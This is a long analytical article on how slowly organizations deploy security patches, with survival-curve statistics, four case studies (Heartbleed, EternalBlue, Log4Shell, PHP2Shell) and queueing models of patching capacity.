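# Institutional Lag in Adopting Defensive Technology

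## What deployment lag is and how it is measured

Deployment lag is the time between a defense becoming available and it working on the systems that need it. Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool, is an ordinary example. It became public in 2022 and let attackers use a doctored Word document to run their own programs on a computer. Microsoft issued a fix. According to *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a report from Qualys, which sells tools for managing such flaws, an average organization started with about 400 vulnerable machines and had fixed more than half of them by day 23. About 65 were still vulnerable after three months and 15 after a year.

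People have measured this delay most closely in software. It also occurs in hospitals, airlines, governments, public health services and armed forces, where it can last for years or decades. The longer the delay, the less good a new defense does, however clever it is. The delay matters more now that AI can find flaws and write fixes quickly, because a fix protects nobody until someone installs it.

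### The stages

Before a defense can work, someone has to recognize the threat and someone, often someone else, has to build a protection against it. Deployment lag starts only once that protection exists. The organization that needs it must then approve, buy, test and install it, and its staff have to use it correctly. Some stages take no time (a free software update needs no purchase), and some repeat, as when a failed test sends the product back to its maker. Other stages exist only in certain settings. For example, a US government system needs a formal approval, called an authorization to operate, before anyone may use it. An AI-enabled defense, meaning one that AI finds, builds, installs or runs, has to get through the same stages, and speeding up one of them helps little if the defense then waits in the next.

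In software, deployment lag is the time between a fix being ready and being deployed. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of security flaws, lists the phases of that process as discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Its *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* marks six events in the life of a flaw, including "fix ready" and "fix deployed".

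Deployment lag can be divided into stages. Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, followed an Australian state health agency and the contractor that maintained its 1,500 servers. The agency's rules allowed two days to learn of an update and set deadlines at the end of the first week for assessing it, the second for testing it and the fourth for installing it, with a further month for checking. Of 132 tasks that overran, 54% were delayed during installation, 15% during testing and 15% during checking. One job, replacing an outdated web browser on some servers, was planned to take one week but took about eleven months, including time spent waiting for someone to approve a price quote.

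### The vocabulary of software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw. Remediation, a broader term, means removing a vulnerability from a running system by patching the system, reconfiguring it or switching it off. Disclosure means telling someone about a vulnerability they did not know of. NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, notes in a draft glossary that one flaw usually goes through several disclosures, but figures on lag nearly always refer to the public one.

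A fix usually exists by the time a flaw is disclosed. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reconstructed the history of 312 flaws and found that the fix came before disclosure in about 86% of cases and after it in 6%. This is an upstream fix, a patch that the software's maker or maintainer has published but that users must still install. The gap between publishing and installing can be very wide when programs are built from other programs. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) studied Maven, a large public collection of Java code libraries that reuse one another, and found that the fix had reached the latest version of every downstream library for only 9% of the flaws studied.

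The exposure window is the period in which attackers can use a flaw on a system that nobody has fixed. It often starts before the deployment lag does. Attackers were using the Follina flaw a month before its disclosure, when defenders had nothing to install. Qualys multiplies machines by days and estimates roughly 33,000 machine-days of exposure for its average organization. About 12,000 of these fell in that first month, so faster installation could not have prevented them, and about 14,600 came after day 23.

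Time-to-exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use by attackers, and it is negative when the attack comes first. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, can add a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog once attacks using it are confirmed. Much of the best data on lag covers flaws in that catalog.

### The survival curve and the half-life

Deployment lag varies so much between systems that a single number describes it badly. Statisticians in medicine and engineering have long used survival curves for this kind of data. Here, the curve S(t) is the share of affected systems still unprotected t days after the starting date. It begins at or near 100% and can only fall or stay level.

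Drawing it takes some care, because machines leave the data before anyone fixes them. Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Secret Life of CVEs*, use the standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator:

Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over every date tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of systems fixed on a date and nᵢ the number still open and under observation just before it. Suppose an organization has 100 vulnerable machines and fixes 30 in the first week, which gives 1 − 30/100 = 0.70. Ten of the remaining 70 then drop off the network with the flaw still in them. In the second week the staff fix 15 of the 60 that are left, a factor of 1 − 15/60 = 0.75, and the curve stands at 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%. Counting the ten lost machines as fixed would have put it at 45%, and counting them as open at 55%.

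The half-life, h, is the time in which half of the systems still unprotected become protected. If h were constant, the share still unprotected after t days would be S(t) = 2^(−t/h), which is a half after h days and a quarter after 2h. In practice, this share levels off well above zero. The systems that stay unprotected long after most have been fixed form the long tail. Many of them are legacy systems, old ones still in use that are hard to update or that the maker no longer supports. Security people call a flaw they expect to stay unpatched indefinitely a "forever day", a usage that CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* records.

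A simple way to allow for the tail is to split the systems into two groups. A share p never gets the fix, and the rest get it with half-life h:

S(t) = (1 − p) × 2^(−t/h) + p

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that for KEV flaws in 2025, 35% of instances (one flaw on one machine) were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, and the open share eventually levelled off at 9%. Setting p = 0.09 leaves 91% of instances that will eventually be fixed. On day 28, the instances in this group that were still open made up 0.35 − 0.09 = 0.26 of the total, so 2^(−28/h) = 0.26/0.91, or about 0.286, and h is about 15.5 days. Over another 28 days, the open part of this group shrinks by the same factor, so the formula gives 0.91 × 0.286² + 0.09, or about 16% of all instances open at day 56.

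This formula has two unknowns and is fitted to only two points, which such a formula can nearly always match. Its 16% for day 56 is too low, since Qualys, the source of the data, found 20.6% still open at day 91. The formula gives less than 11% for day 91 because it leaves out a slow middle group. If the 9% tail is right, the remainder had a half-life of about 18 days between day 7 and day 28 but about 54 days between day 28 and day 91, because organizations fix the easy machines first. The formula also starts at 100%, although organizations had already fixed about 12% of instances before the listing. "Still open at day 364" does not necessarily mean "never fixed", though the curve had almost flattened by then.

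The formula is still useful for comparing the effects of the half-life, h, and the share of instances that nobody fixes, p. The area under a survival curve is the average time a system spends unprotected. Over the first year, that is roughly (1 − p) × h/0.693 + 365p, or 53 days per instance in this case, and 33 of those days come from the 9% that nobody fixes. Halving the half-life would save about 10 days, and halving the unfixed share would save about 15. These figures are rough, because the slow middle group makes the true total larger and the unfixed share's part of it smaller. Even so, an organization can probably get much faster at ordinary patching and still keep most of its exposure.

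### Why published figures disagree

Published medians for fixing a vulnerability include 9, 34, 43 and 100 days. These are answers to different questions.

Measured lag depends on which events mark its start and end. Qualys measures from both the day CISA lists a flaw and the day a scanner first finds it on the machine in question. In the 2025 data, 68% of instances were still open seven days after listing, compared with 60% seven days after detection. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) measures from the release in which the flaw first appeared, so it includes time when possibly nobody knew about the flaw. The endpoint also varies. The 34-day median from Przymus and colleagues covers the time programmers took to change source code, but not the time users then took to install the result.

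Measured lag also depends on whether the count is per instance or per organization. The 9-day median is per instance, in Qualys's data. The 43-day median comes from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which, according to CyberScoop, covered more than 13,000 organizations and measured when each had fully patched a flaw. By that measure, a single unpatched machine means the organization has not finished. If every machine had a 91% chance of getting the fix, independently of the others, an organization with 20 machines would have only a 15% chance of finishing. Machines in one organization are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. Verizon found that organizations had fully remediated just 26% of the KEV flaws, which is compatible with most individual machines being patched.

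Measured lag also depends on which flaws are counted. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) gives a median of 100 days, based on data from almost 300 companies, but this covers vulnerabilities in general, most of which are never attacked. The same companies took 392 days to patch 75%. The 100-day figure for 2019 and the 9-day figure for 2025 therefore don't show that patching became eleven times faster.

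Probably the most misleading way to measure lag is to leave out unfixed cases. If eight of ten machines are fixed in 10 days and two are still unfixed after a year, the average over closed cases is 10 days, but the average over all ten is already above 80 and rises daily. If the staff then fix one of the remaining two, the closed-case average jumps to 49 days, so a team that is clearing its backlog appears to slow down. Something like the reverse happened in the KEV data between the 2024 and 2025 reporting years. The average time from detection to closure fell from 32 days to 23.6 and the median stayed at 9, but the share of instances still open at day 28 rose from 27% to 35%.

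Research papers have the same problem. Przymus and colleagues kept only flaws that developers fixed within a year, about 62,800 of 97,700 flaw-project pairs, so their 34-day figure doesn't cover the rest. Dissanayake and colleagues could compute delays only for the 232 closed tasks out of 268, because the others had no end date.

Even a complete average does not show how waiting times are distributed. Omelchenko (2026), in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, gives a formula for organizations that install patches at fixed intervals. If the interval is T days and each round reaches a share α of the machines still waiting, the mean wait is T/2 + T(1 − α)/α. An organization that patches every machine every 60 days has a mean wait of 30 days, and so does one that patches every 30 days but reaches two thirds of the waiting machines each time. No machine in the first organization waits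 more than 60 days, but about 4% of those in the second are still waiting after three rounds. Omelchenko also warns that a closed ticket in a tracking system does not prove that the patch is running on the machine.

### Defenses that take years

A patch for a known flaw spreads fastest at the start, since the organizations that need it already run the software and many have a routine for updating it. New kinds of defense tend to spread slowly at first. Everett Rogers described the usual pattern in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). A few adopt early while others watch how they fare. Adoption speeds up as experience spreads by word of mouth, then slows when only the reluctant remain. The share of adopters, plotted against time, forms an S-shaped curve.

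Rogers divided adopters into groups, from the first 2.5% ("innovators") to the last 16% ("laggards"). These percentages are a convention based on cutting a bell curve at fixed distances from its mean, so they cannot predict how long a particular defense will take to spread. Rogers also thought preventive innovations spread unusually slowly, because their benefit is that something bad doesn't happen, and the adopter may never know whether it would have happened otherwise.

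A common formula for the S-shaped curve is the logistic, A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where A is the share protected, K the ceiling, r the speed and m the midpoint. The survival curve is S(t) = 1 − A(t), and 1 − K corresponds to p above. Adoption takes about 4.4/r to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, or nearly 15 years at r = 0.3 per year.

Early figures poorly predict where such a curve will level off. While adoption is low, the formula is close to exponential growth, so a defense that will eventually reach 30% of systems can look just like one that will reach 95%. The difference shows only as growth begins to slow, which takes most of a decade if the midpoint is ten years away.

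## How quickly organizations fixed four major software flaws

Heartbleed, EternalBlue, Log4Shell and PHP2Shell are the popular names of software flaws that became public between 2014 and 2026. Each flaw put a large part of the world's computers at risk, and each had a free patch for at least some versions of the software before most attacks began. They are useful cases because few people disputed that the patch was urgent. The measurements vary considerably in quality, and only Heartbleed has anything close to a full survival curve.

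### Heartbleed

Many web servers use OpenSSL, a free code library, to encrypt their traffic. To check that a connection was still alive, a computer could send the server a short message and its length, and the server would send the message back. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive the rest from the server's memory, which could hold passwords or the private key that proves the server's identity. OpenSSL's maintainers published a fix on April 7, 2014, the day the flaw became public.

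Anyone could test a server for Heartbleed from outside, so Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for it repeatedly. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) estimates that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were vulnerable at the start. The first scan, about two days after disclosure, found 11.5% still vulnerable, and by June 4 the share was 3.1%. Among all encrypted web servers, the share fell from 6.0% to 1.9% over the same eight weeks. Most of the drop came in the first two weeks, after which the decline nearly stopped.

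The estimate of how many sites were vulnerable at disclosure is very loose, ranging from 24% to 55%, but even the low end implies that many were fixed quickly. A fall from 24% to 11.5% in two days means a half-life of 1.9 days, and a fall from 55% means 0.9 days. Over the next eight weeks the half-life averaged about a month, and by the end it was much longer. Between 6% and 13% of the sites vulnerable at disclosure were still vulnerable in June.

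After patching a server, its owner also needed a new private key, a new certificate (the file that ties the key to the site's name) and a cancellation of the old certificate, because an attacker who had already copied the old key could still impersonate the site. Of the popular sites that were vulnerable in the first scan, 73% patched, but only about 10% replaced their certificates within the following month. Of those that did, 14% kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, found a higher rate, but owners had still reissued only 27% of vulnerable certificates after three weeks. Their sample probably included sites that had patched before Durumeric and colleagues first scanned, and quick patchers may well have been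 more thorough.

Durumeric and colleagues also ran an experiment on the slow group. Three weeks after disclosure, they looked up contact addresses for the networks behind about 150,000 vulnerable machines and split the contacts at random. Half got an email on April 28 that listed their vulnerable machines and explained how to fix them, and the other half got theirs on May 7. Between those dates, operators patched 39.5% of the machines in the notified group and 26.8% in the other group, a relative increase of 47%.

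It's striking that an email made any difference, since Heartbleed had been in the news worldwide for three weeks by then. Some operators presumably knew about the flaw but didn't know that their own systems had it. The effect was limited to one extra machine patched for every eight in the notified group, and about 60% of that group stayed vulnerable throughout the experiment. In January 2017, nearly three years after the fix, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, still found about 200,000 vulnerable services.

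### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency wrote EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in the first version of SMB, the system Windows computers use to share files. It let an attacker run programs on another machine without a password. Microsoft published a patch for the flaw on March 14, 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue online a month later. On May 12, 59 days after the patch, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread, encrypting files and demanding payment. NotPetya followed on June 27, 105 days after the patch. It displayed a similar demand for payment but was built to destroy data.

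The UK National Audit Office found in *Investigation: WannaCry Cyber Attack and the NHS* (2017) that the attack disrupted at least 34% of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had sent alerts on March 17 and April 28 telling organizations to install the patch, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they did. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

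That 34% measures how many trusts were disrupted, not how many had failed to patch. It includes trusts that had no infection, which were more than half of those disrupted and suffered because they shut down systems as a precaution or relied on others that were infected. This makes the figure too high as an estimate of the unpatched share. It also leaves out unpatched trusts that the worm had not reached before Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found and triggered a switch in its code that stopped it the same day, which makes the estimate too low.

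Unsupported software was a smaller part of the problem than people assumed at the time. Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014, ran on only about 5% of NHS devices. Every infected organization had unpatched or unsupported Windows machines, but most of those ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. Microsoft released a free patch for XP only after WannaCry began spreading.

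NotPetya made the few remaining unpatched machines a danger to patched ones too. It got into companies through a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program, used EternalBlue to infect unpatched machines, and collected passwords from each machine's memory. With an administrator's password, it could also take over patched machines, so a company that had patched 99% of its computers could still lose most of them. Some machines elsewhere stayed unpatched long afterward. In August 2018, 17 months after the patch was released, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had to stop production after a variant of WannaCry spread through its unpatched factory machines.

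### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to record events. Vulnerable versions treated certain text in those records as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. If an attacker got such text recorded, for instance by typing it into a login form, the server could download and run the attacker's program. The flaw became public on December 9, 2021, and a first fix followed within about a day, but it was incomplete. The maintainers released three more versions before the end of the month, so teams that had patched promptly had to install updates again, in some cases more than once.

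Log4j's users had the harder problem of finding it, because most organizations had never chosen to install it. A programmer includes one library, which includes another, which includes Log4j, and a company then buys the finished product with no list of its parts. In *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability*, Wetter and Ringland (2021) of Google counted almost 36,000 packages in the Maven collection that relied on affected versions, about 8% of the total. (A later, stricter count gave 17,000.) In more than 80% of the packages, Log4j was more than one layer down, and each layer may have to wait for the one below it to publish a fix. Within a week, maintainers had fixed nearly 5,000 packages.

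The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and company executives, reported on the episode in *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). No one had a list of Log4j's users, so no one could notify them as Durumeric and colleagues had done with Heartbleed. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted, and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure.

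Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, found the Log4j flaw on about 10% of the machines and other assets its customers scanned in December 2021, and on 2.5% on October 1, 2022. Counting organizations again gives a much higher figure than counting assets, since 72% of organizations still had at least one vulnerable asset on that date. Of the assets still vulnerable, 29% had been free of the flaw at some point and then got it back, which can happen when someone installs a new program that contains an old version of Log4j. A survival curve doesn't show these recurrences. Software that people keep rebuilding from existing components needs repeated checks, even after the flaw has been fixed.

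Later figures depend heavily on what counts as vulnerable. Veracode, a company that tests program code, reported in December 2023 that 38% of the applications using Log4j ran an unsafe version. Only 2.8% ran a version with Log4Shell itself. Another 3.8% had a lesser flaw, and 32% used the older 1.2 series, which Log4Shell does not affect but nobody has maintained since 2015. Sonatype, which operates Maven's main collection, found that 13% of Log4j downloads in 2024 were of vulnerable versions. This figure doesn't measure how many running systems were vulnerable, and automated build tools may download the same file thousands of times. But it does show that three years later, people were still building software with the flaw when a free replacement was available from the same page.

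### PHP2Shell

The programming language PHP runs on nearly 70% of websites, including those built with WordPress, according to ABC News' *Urgent security fix issued for code vital to estimated 70%* (2026). PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, that can let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. The bugs were over a decade old. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed them in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, the security firm Calif built working exploits with help from AI.

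OpenAI, whose models had helped find the flaws, said it spent two months leading a group of maintainers, researchers and security companies that prepared fixes and protections. The largest web hosts got the patches before the public release on October 21, 2026, so much of the deployment lag was already over for their customers by then.

The flaw did not stay completely secret before the announcement. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit it to October 17, which gives a time-to-exploit of minus four days if an attempt counts as a use. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin,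 2026).

#### Who could install the fix

PHP's developers released fixed versions only for the branches they still support, 8.2 to 8.5. The *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* from Censys, an internet-scanning company, lists no official fixed release for 8.1 or older. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026) reports an October 20 scan that found 4.4 million PHP services on the public internet. Of those with a readable version, 79% ran an unsupported branch, which the official fixes did not cover. The most common branch was 7.4, which the developers stopped supporting in 2022.

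In the adoption formula, the official patch had a ceiling of roughly 20% unless owners also moved to a newer branch. Moving takes much more work than patching because each new branch drops or changes features that older websites rely on. The ceiling assumes that all the older branches have the flaws. According to a leaked post, everything since PHP 5 did, but PHP had not confirmed this when Modat published. Bugs over ten years old would affect most of branches 7.x, 8.0 and 8.1, which alone make up 46% of the services.

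Owners of services on supported PHP branches were also slow to update. PHP's previous releases had come out on September 24. By Modat's counts, about 14% of these services ran their branch's newest version 26 days later, ranging from 6.5% on branch 8.2 to 24.6% on 8.5. If updates continued at that rate, the half-life of outdated services would be about four months.

All such counts rely on the version number a server reports, which can be misleading. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) points out that a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, still reports its PHP version as 8.3.6. Ubuntu copies security fixes into the version it originally shipped without changing the number. Some distributors also still maintain branches that PHP itself has dropped. The share of protected servers is therefore higher than the scans suggest, possibly much higher. Censys' tracker also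 counts a service as patched on the day a scan first detects a fixed version, so the upgrade may have happened earlier.

#### Deadlines and shutdowns

DiMolfetta (2026) reported on October 27 in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that US agencies had two days left to address the flaws. The October 29 deadline was eight days after the fix, far sooner than Verizon's 43-day median.

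Some organizations switched systems off, which was the fastest form of remediation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised anyone who could not patch immediately to consider it. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, as did government agencies in several European countries, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell*, a briefing from that week. Switching off needs no testing and works on any software branch, however old. It also causes users some of the disruption an attack would have caused, so it is suitable for a few days while waiting for a patch, but not for a server that will never get one.

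#### Why the mass break-ins did not come

Five days after the release, nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organization. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by October 26, a research lab in Delft had recorded over 50,000 attempts from more than 600 addresses, and the security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency. The confirmed successes were on honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on unpatched honeypots deliberately configured to make the attack easy. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, quotes Hutchins, the researcher who had stopped WannaCry, calling this the best confirmation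 so far.

Whittaker says servers avoided widespread compromise because the big hosts had the fix early and the flaws were hard to exploit. The second reason probably mattered more. Many servers never got the fix, and attackers were trying millions of times a day. If the flaws had been easy to exploit, those servers would have been compromised in the first week, whatever the big hosts did. Germany's cyber agency, which had planned for a much faster attack, also found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. Early distribution was still important because it protected the companies with the most websites in case the flaws did prove easy to exploit.

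It is unclear how long the difficulty will last. The security firm Trail of Bits has an unreleased exploit that its chief executive calls "production-grade". Sanabria, a security practitioner, wrote in late October that the public exploits did not work, but that somebody would probably eventually repeat what Calif and Trail of Bits had done. Whittaker expected patching to continue for some time.

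### Comparing the four

| Flaw | Fix published | What the source counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | April 7, 2014 | Popular encrypted sites still vulnerable | 24–55% at disclosure, 11.5% on day 2, 3.1% on day 58 | Durumeric and colleagues |
| EternalBlue | March 14, 2017 | English health trusts disrupted by WannaCry | At least 34% on day 59 | National Audit Office |
| Log4Shell | December 10, 2021 | Scanned assets still vulnerable | About 10% in the first month, 2.5% on day 295 | Tenable |
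| PHP2Shell | October 21, 2026 | PHP services on branches with no official fix | 79% on the day before release | Modat |

The rows count different things, so it is safer to compare how far each figure fell. The Heartbleed figure fell by about three quarters between day 2 and day 58, after an even steeper fall in the first two days. The Log4Shell figure also fell by three quarters, but over about ten months. The Heartbleed scans clearly show a fast first phase followed by a long tail. The other cases fit this pattern but don't prove it, because Log4Shell has only two comparable points and the evidence for EternalBlue's tail is that worms kept infecting machines.

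Publicity seems to explain a good part of the first phase. More than half of the vulnerable popular sites fixed Heartbleed within two days, while PHP's September releases, which made no headlines, had reached about 14% of supported services after 26 days. The software and the people running it differ, and hidden fixes like Ubuntu's lower the PHP figure, but the gap is very large. EternalBlue also fits this pattern, since Microsoft's bulletin and two NHS alerts reached specialists, but the flaw made the front pages only when the worm spread. Sanabria hoped that the fuss over PHP2Shell had at least got security staff the support they needed to patch critical systems. The notification experiment suggests that publicity does much less for the tail. After three weeks of news coverage, telling operators which of their own machines were vulnerable still helped, but most of those machines stayed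 vulnerable.

How easy the component is to find would explain why organizations fixed Heartbleed and Log4Shell at different speeds. An outsider could test for Heartbleed with one message, whereas Log4j might sit five layers down in a product whose buyer had never heard of it. But finding the flaw is not enough. A hospital could easily check whether a Windows computer had the March patch against EternalBlue, yet some computers stayed unpatched. PHP is easy to find on a public website, but Sanabria notes that it also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and office equipment, whose owners may not know it is there.

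Software age is the weakest explanation for slow fixes, though people cite it most often. Heartbleed affected only OpenSSL versions from 2012 onward, so servers still running older versions were safe from it. Log4Shell also affected only newer versions, not the abandoned 1.2 series of Log4j. In the NHS, most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported. Age slows remediation when a flaw affects versions the maker no longer fixes, and PHP2Shell is the only one of the four cases in which most of the exposed systems ran such versions. The neglect of PHP updates was visible well before October. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found in June 2026 that over 70% of the WordPress installations it could reach ran outdated PHP, although newer versions were free.

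## Why patching takes weeks: limited capacity, testing and downtime

Even a free patch takes staff time to install and often requires some downtime. Patching a single website may take minutes, but in a company with thousands of machines, the patch passes through several teams and can wait at each one for longer than the work itself takes.

### One patch, step by step

Suppose the maker of an application server, the program on which a company runs its internal software, publishes a patch. The company first needs an inventory of the machines that run the product and the version on each. Inventories go out of date when staff set up a test machine and forget it, or when a department buys its own equipment, and any machine missing from the inventory can stay unpatched by accident. Nurse (2025), in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, a review of why organizations do or don't patch, notes that patching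 tools can turn up machines the administrators did not know they had.

The security team then ranks the patch against everything else waiting. Of the 48,172 new vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, Qualys counts only 357, or 0.74%, as remotely exploitable flaws that attackers were using and that had working exploit code. Good ranking can therefore save a lot of work, but the team has to rank flaws before it knows which ones attackers will use. The ranking also depends on the company's own network, since a firewall may already block the attack. A patch ranked too low can sit for months with no sign of a problem until someone attacks.

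Next, staff test the patch on a copy of the system to check that the company's applications still work. Some systems have no such copy. If the test fails, either the patch's maker has to fix it or the company has to change its own application before installing the patch.

Someone must then approve the change. According to Omelchenko, the security team usually reports on patching deadlines, while a separate change-management team controls approvals, maintenance windows and change freezes (periods when nobody may alter a system). The security team therefore often has to answer for delays it doesn't control.

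An approved patch waits for the next maintenance window, a scheduled time when the system can be taken offline. If the window is monthly, a patch that misses it by a day waits almost another month. Live patching updates a program while it runs, without a restart. In a survey that Nurse cites, 46% of organizations used live patching and 76% automated at least some patching.

Installation fails on some machines because, for example, a laptop is switched off or its user keeps postponing the restart. Some legacy systems can't be patched because the maker no longer produces patches or the fixed version needs newer hardware. A company can move such a machine to an isolated part of the network or block the traffic an attack would need (virtual patching). Either measure reduces the danger but leaves the flaw in place, and a later change to the network can expose it again.

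Finally, staff should scan the machines again to check that the patch is running. If they skip this step, the recorded lag is shorter than the real one.

At the Australian health agency that Dissanayake and colleagues followed, most of the overruns happened during installation. Qualys's figures by type of machine suggest why. In a set of 52 well-documented KEV flaws, the median time to fix laptops, desktops and similar machines was consistently under 14 days. It was 125 days for a flaw in WebLogic, an application server, and 232 days for one in IOS XE, the software on many Cisco routers and switches. Organizations can patch laptops automatically and restart them overnight, but restarting a router may cut off everyone who connects through it. The 52 flaws are not a random sample, but the gap is too wide for sampling to explain.

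### More flaws and slower completion

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers November 2024 to October 2025 and combines data from police forces, insurers, forensic firms and others. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary*, organizations fully remediated 26% of KEV flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. The median organization also had more KEV flaws to patch, 16 compared with 11 the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

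Sixteen flaws in a year can be a lot of work, because one flaw can affect hundreds of machines and the same staff handle all the other patches. Qualys's records for the same year contain 527 million KEV instances from about 10,000 organizations. The average is around 50,000 per organization, although large companies pull it up.

The same records show the trend over four years, each running from November to October:

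| Year ending | KEV instances | Open 7 days after detection | Open 7 days after listing | Open 28 days after listing | Open 364 days after listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69 million | 62.1% | 61.5% | 44.6% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 121 million | 63.5% | 70.7% | 34.8% | 7.3% |
| 2024 | 296 million | 58.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 527 million | 60.2% | 68.1% | 35.0% | 9.0% |

Patching improved for two years and then got worse. The first year is a poor baseline because CISA had just started the catalog. Between 2024 and 2025, Verizon's median time for full patching rose to 43 days, while the median for closed instances stayed at 9 days.

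Both medians can be right, because Verizon's depends on the last machine in each organization. Suppose an organization has 20 vulnerable machines, and each one still waiting has an even chance of getting the patch in any 9-day period, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 have it by day t is

(1 − 2^(−t/9))^20,

which reaches one half on about day 44. The close match with Verizon's figure is a coincidence, but the example shows how one median can rise while the other stays put. With 40 machines instead of 20, the organization would need about 9 more days to finish, even though its staff patched each machine as fast as before.

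### When work arrives faster than staff can finish it

A temporary rise in workload can cause delays long after it ends. For example, a team that can close 12 items a month keeps up if 10 arrive each month. If 16 arrive, it falls four further behind every month and has a backlog of 48 after a year. An item that joins the back of that queue waits four months (48/12). If arrivals then drop back to 10, the team gains only two items a month, so it needs two years to clear the backlog.

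Waits grow even before the team reaches its limit, because work arrives unevenly. In the standard queueing model, where arrivals and job lengths are random, an item spends an average of

1/(μ − λ)

months between arriving and being finished, where μ is the number of items the team can close per month and λ is the number that arrive. With μ at 12, that is half a month for 10 arrivals, one month for 11 and two months for 11.5. A team that looks efficiently busy on paper may therefore be quite slow.

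Few teams take items strictly in order. If the team facing 16 arrivals each month picks the 12 easiest, it can close those as quickly as ever while the other four stay open. The median for closed items doesn't change, and the survival curve levels off at 25%. This probably partly explains why Qualys found a steady 9-day median alongside a growing tail.

However, the model assumes a fixed capacity, which fits Qualys's data poorly. Closures rose 68%, from 285 million in 2024 to 480 million in 2025. Automatic updates probably account for much of the increase, since one command can patch thousands of machines. Limited staff time therefore explains the pace of patching on machines that need individual attention better than it explains the total number of closures.

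### Whether patching has a speed limit

At their best, organizations fix only 30% to 40% of known exploited vulnerability (KEV) instances in the first week after detection, according to a passage of Verizon's report quoted in runZero's *Beyond bugs*. The report suggests that the data may be a first measurement of the "speed of light" for remediation, a theoretical limit. Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, went further in a presentation covered in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, calling it "impossible" to patch faster at present volumes. Pinto recommended defenses that limit what attackers can reach, such as dividing a network into separate parts.

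Over four years, the share of vulnerability instances fixed within a week of detection stayed between 36% and 42%, while the number of instances grew almost eightfold. This suggests a bottleneck that extra effort hasn't removed. The figure is better read as the speed of ordinary patching under current rules on testing and downtime, which organizations can change, than as a true limit. A true limit would hold for even the fastest organizations, and this figure is an average over thousands. Owners of popular websites fixed more than half of the servers vulnerable to Heartbleed within two days.

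Qualys concludes that only automated remediation can close the gap, but it sells automated remediation. That is a reason to doubt its conclusion more than its counts, especially as Pinto drew a different lesson from much the same evidence. The counts are also hard to reconcile with Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), in which more than half of the affected assets were unremediated in nearly every product category, compared with Qualys's 9% after a year. The two companies evidently count differently, so the year-to-year changes in their data are more reliable than the levels.

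The number of instances can also rise without any new threat. A scanning company may sign up more customers, its customers may scan more of their machines, or CISA may list a flaw in a very common program. Qualys attributes part of the growth to broader coverage of organizations, but also says the number of organizations grew only modestly. Verizon's median workload is a better guide because it counts flaws per organization, so extra machines do not inflate it. It rose by 45%, while Qualys's instances rose by 78%. The work did increase, but probably by less than 78%.

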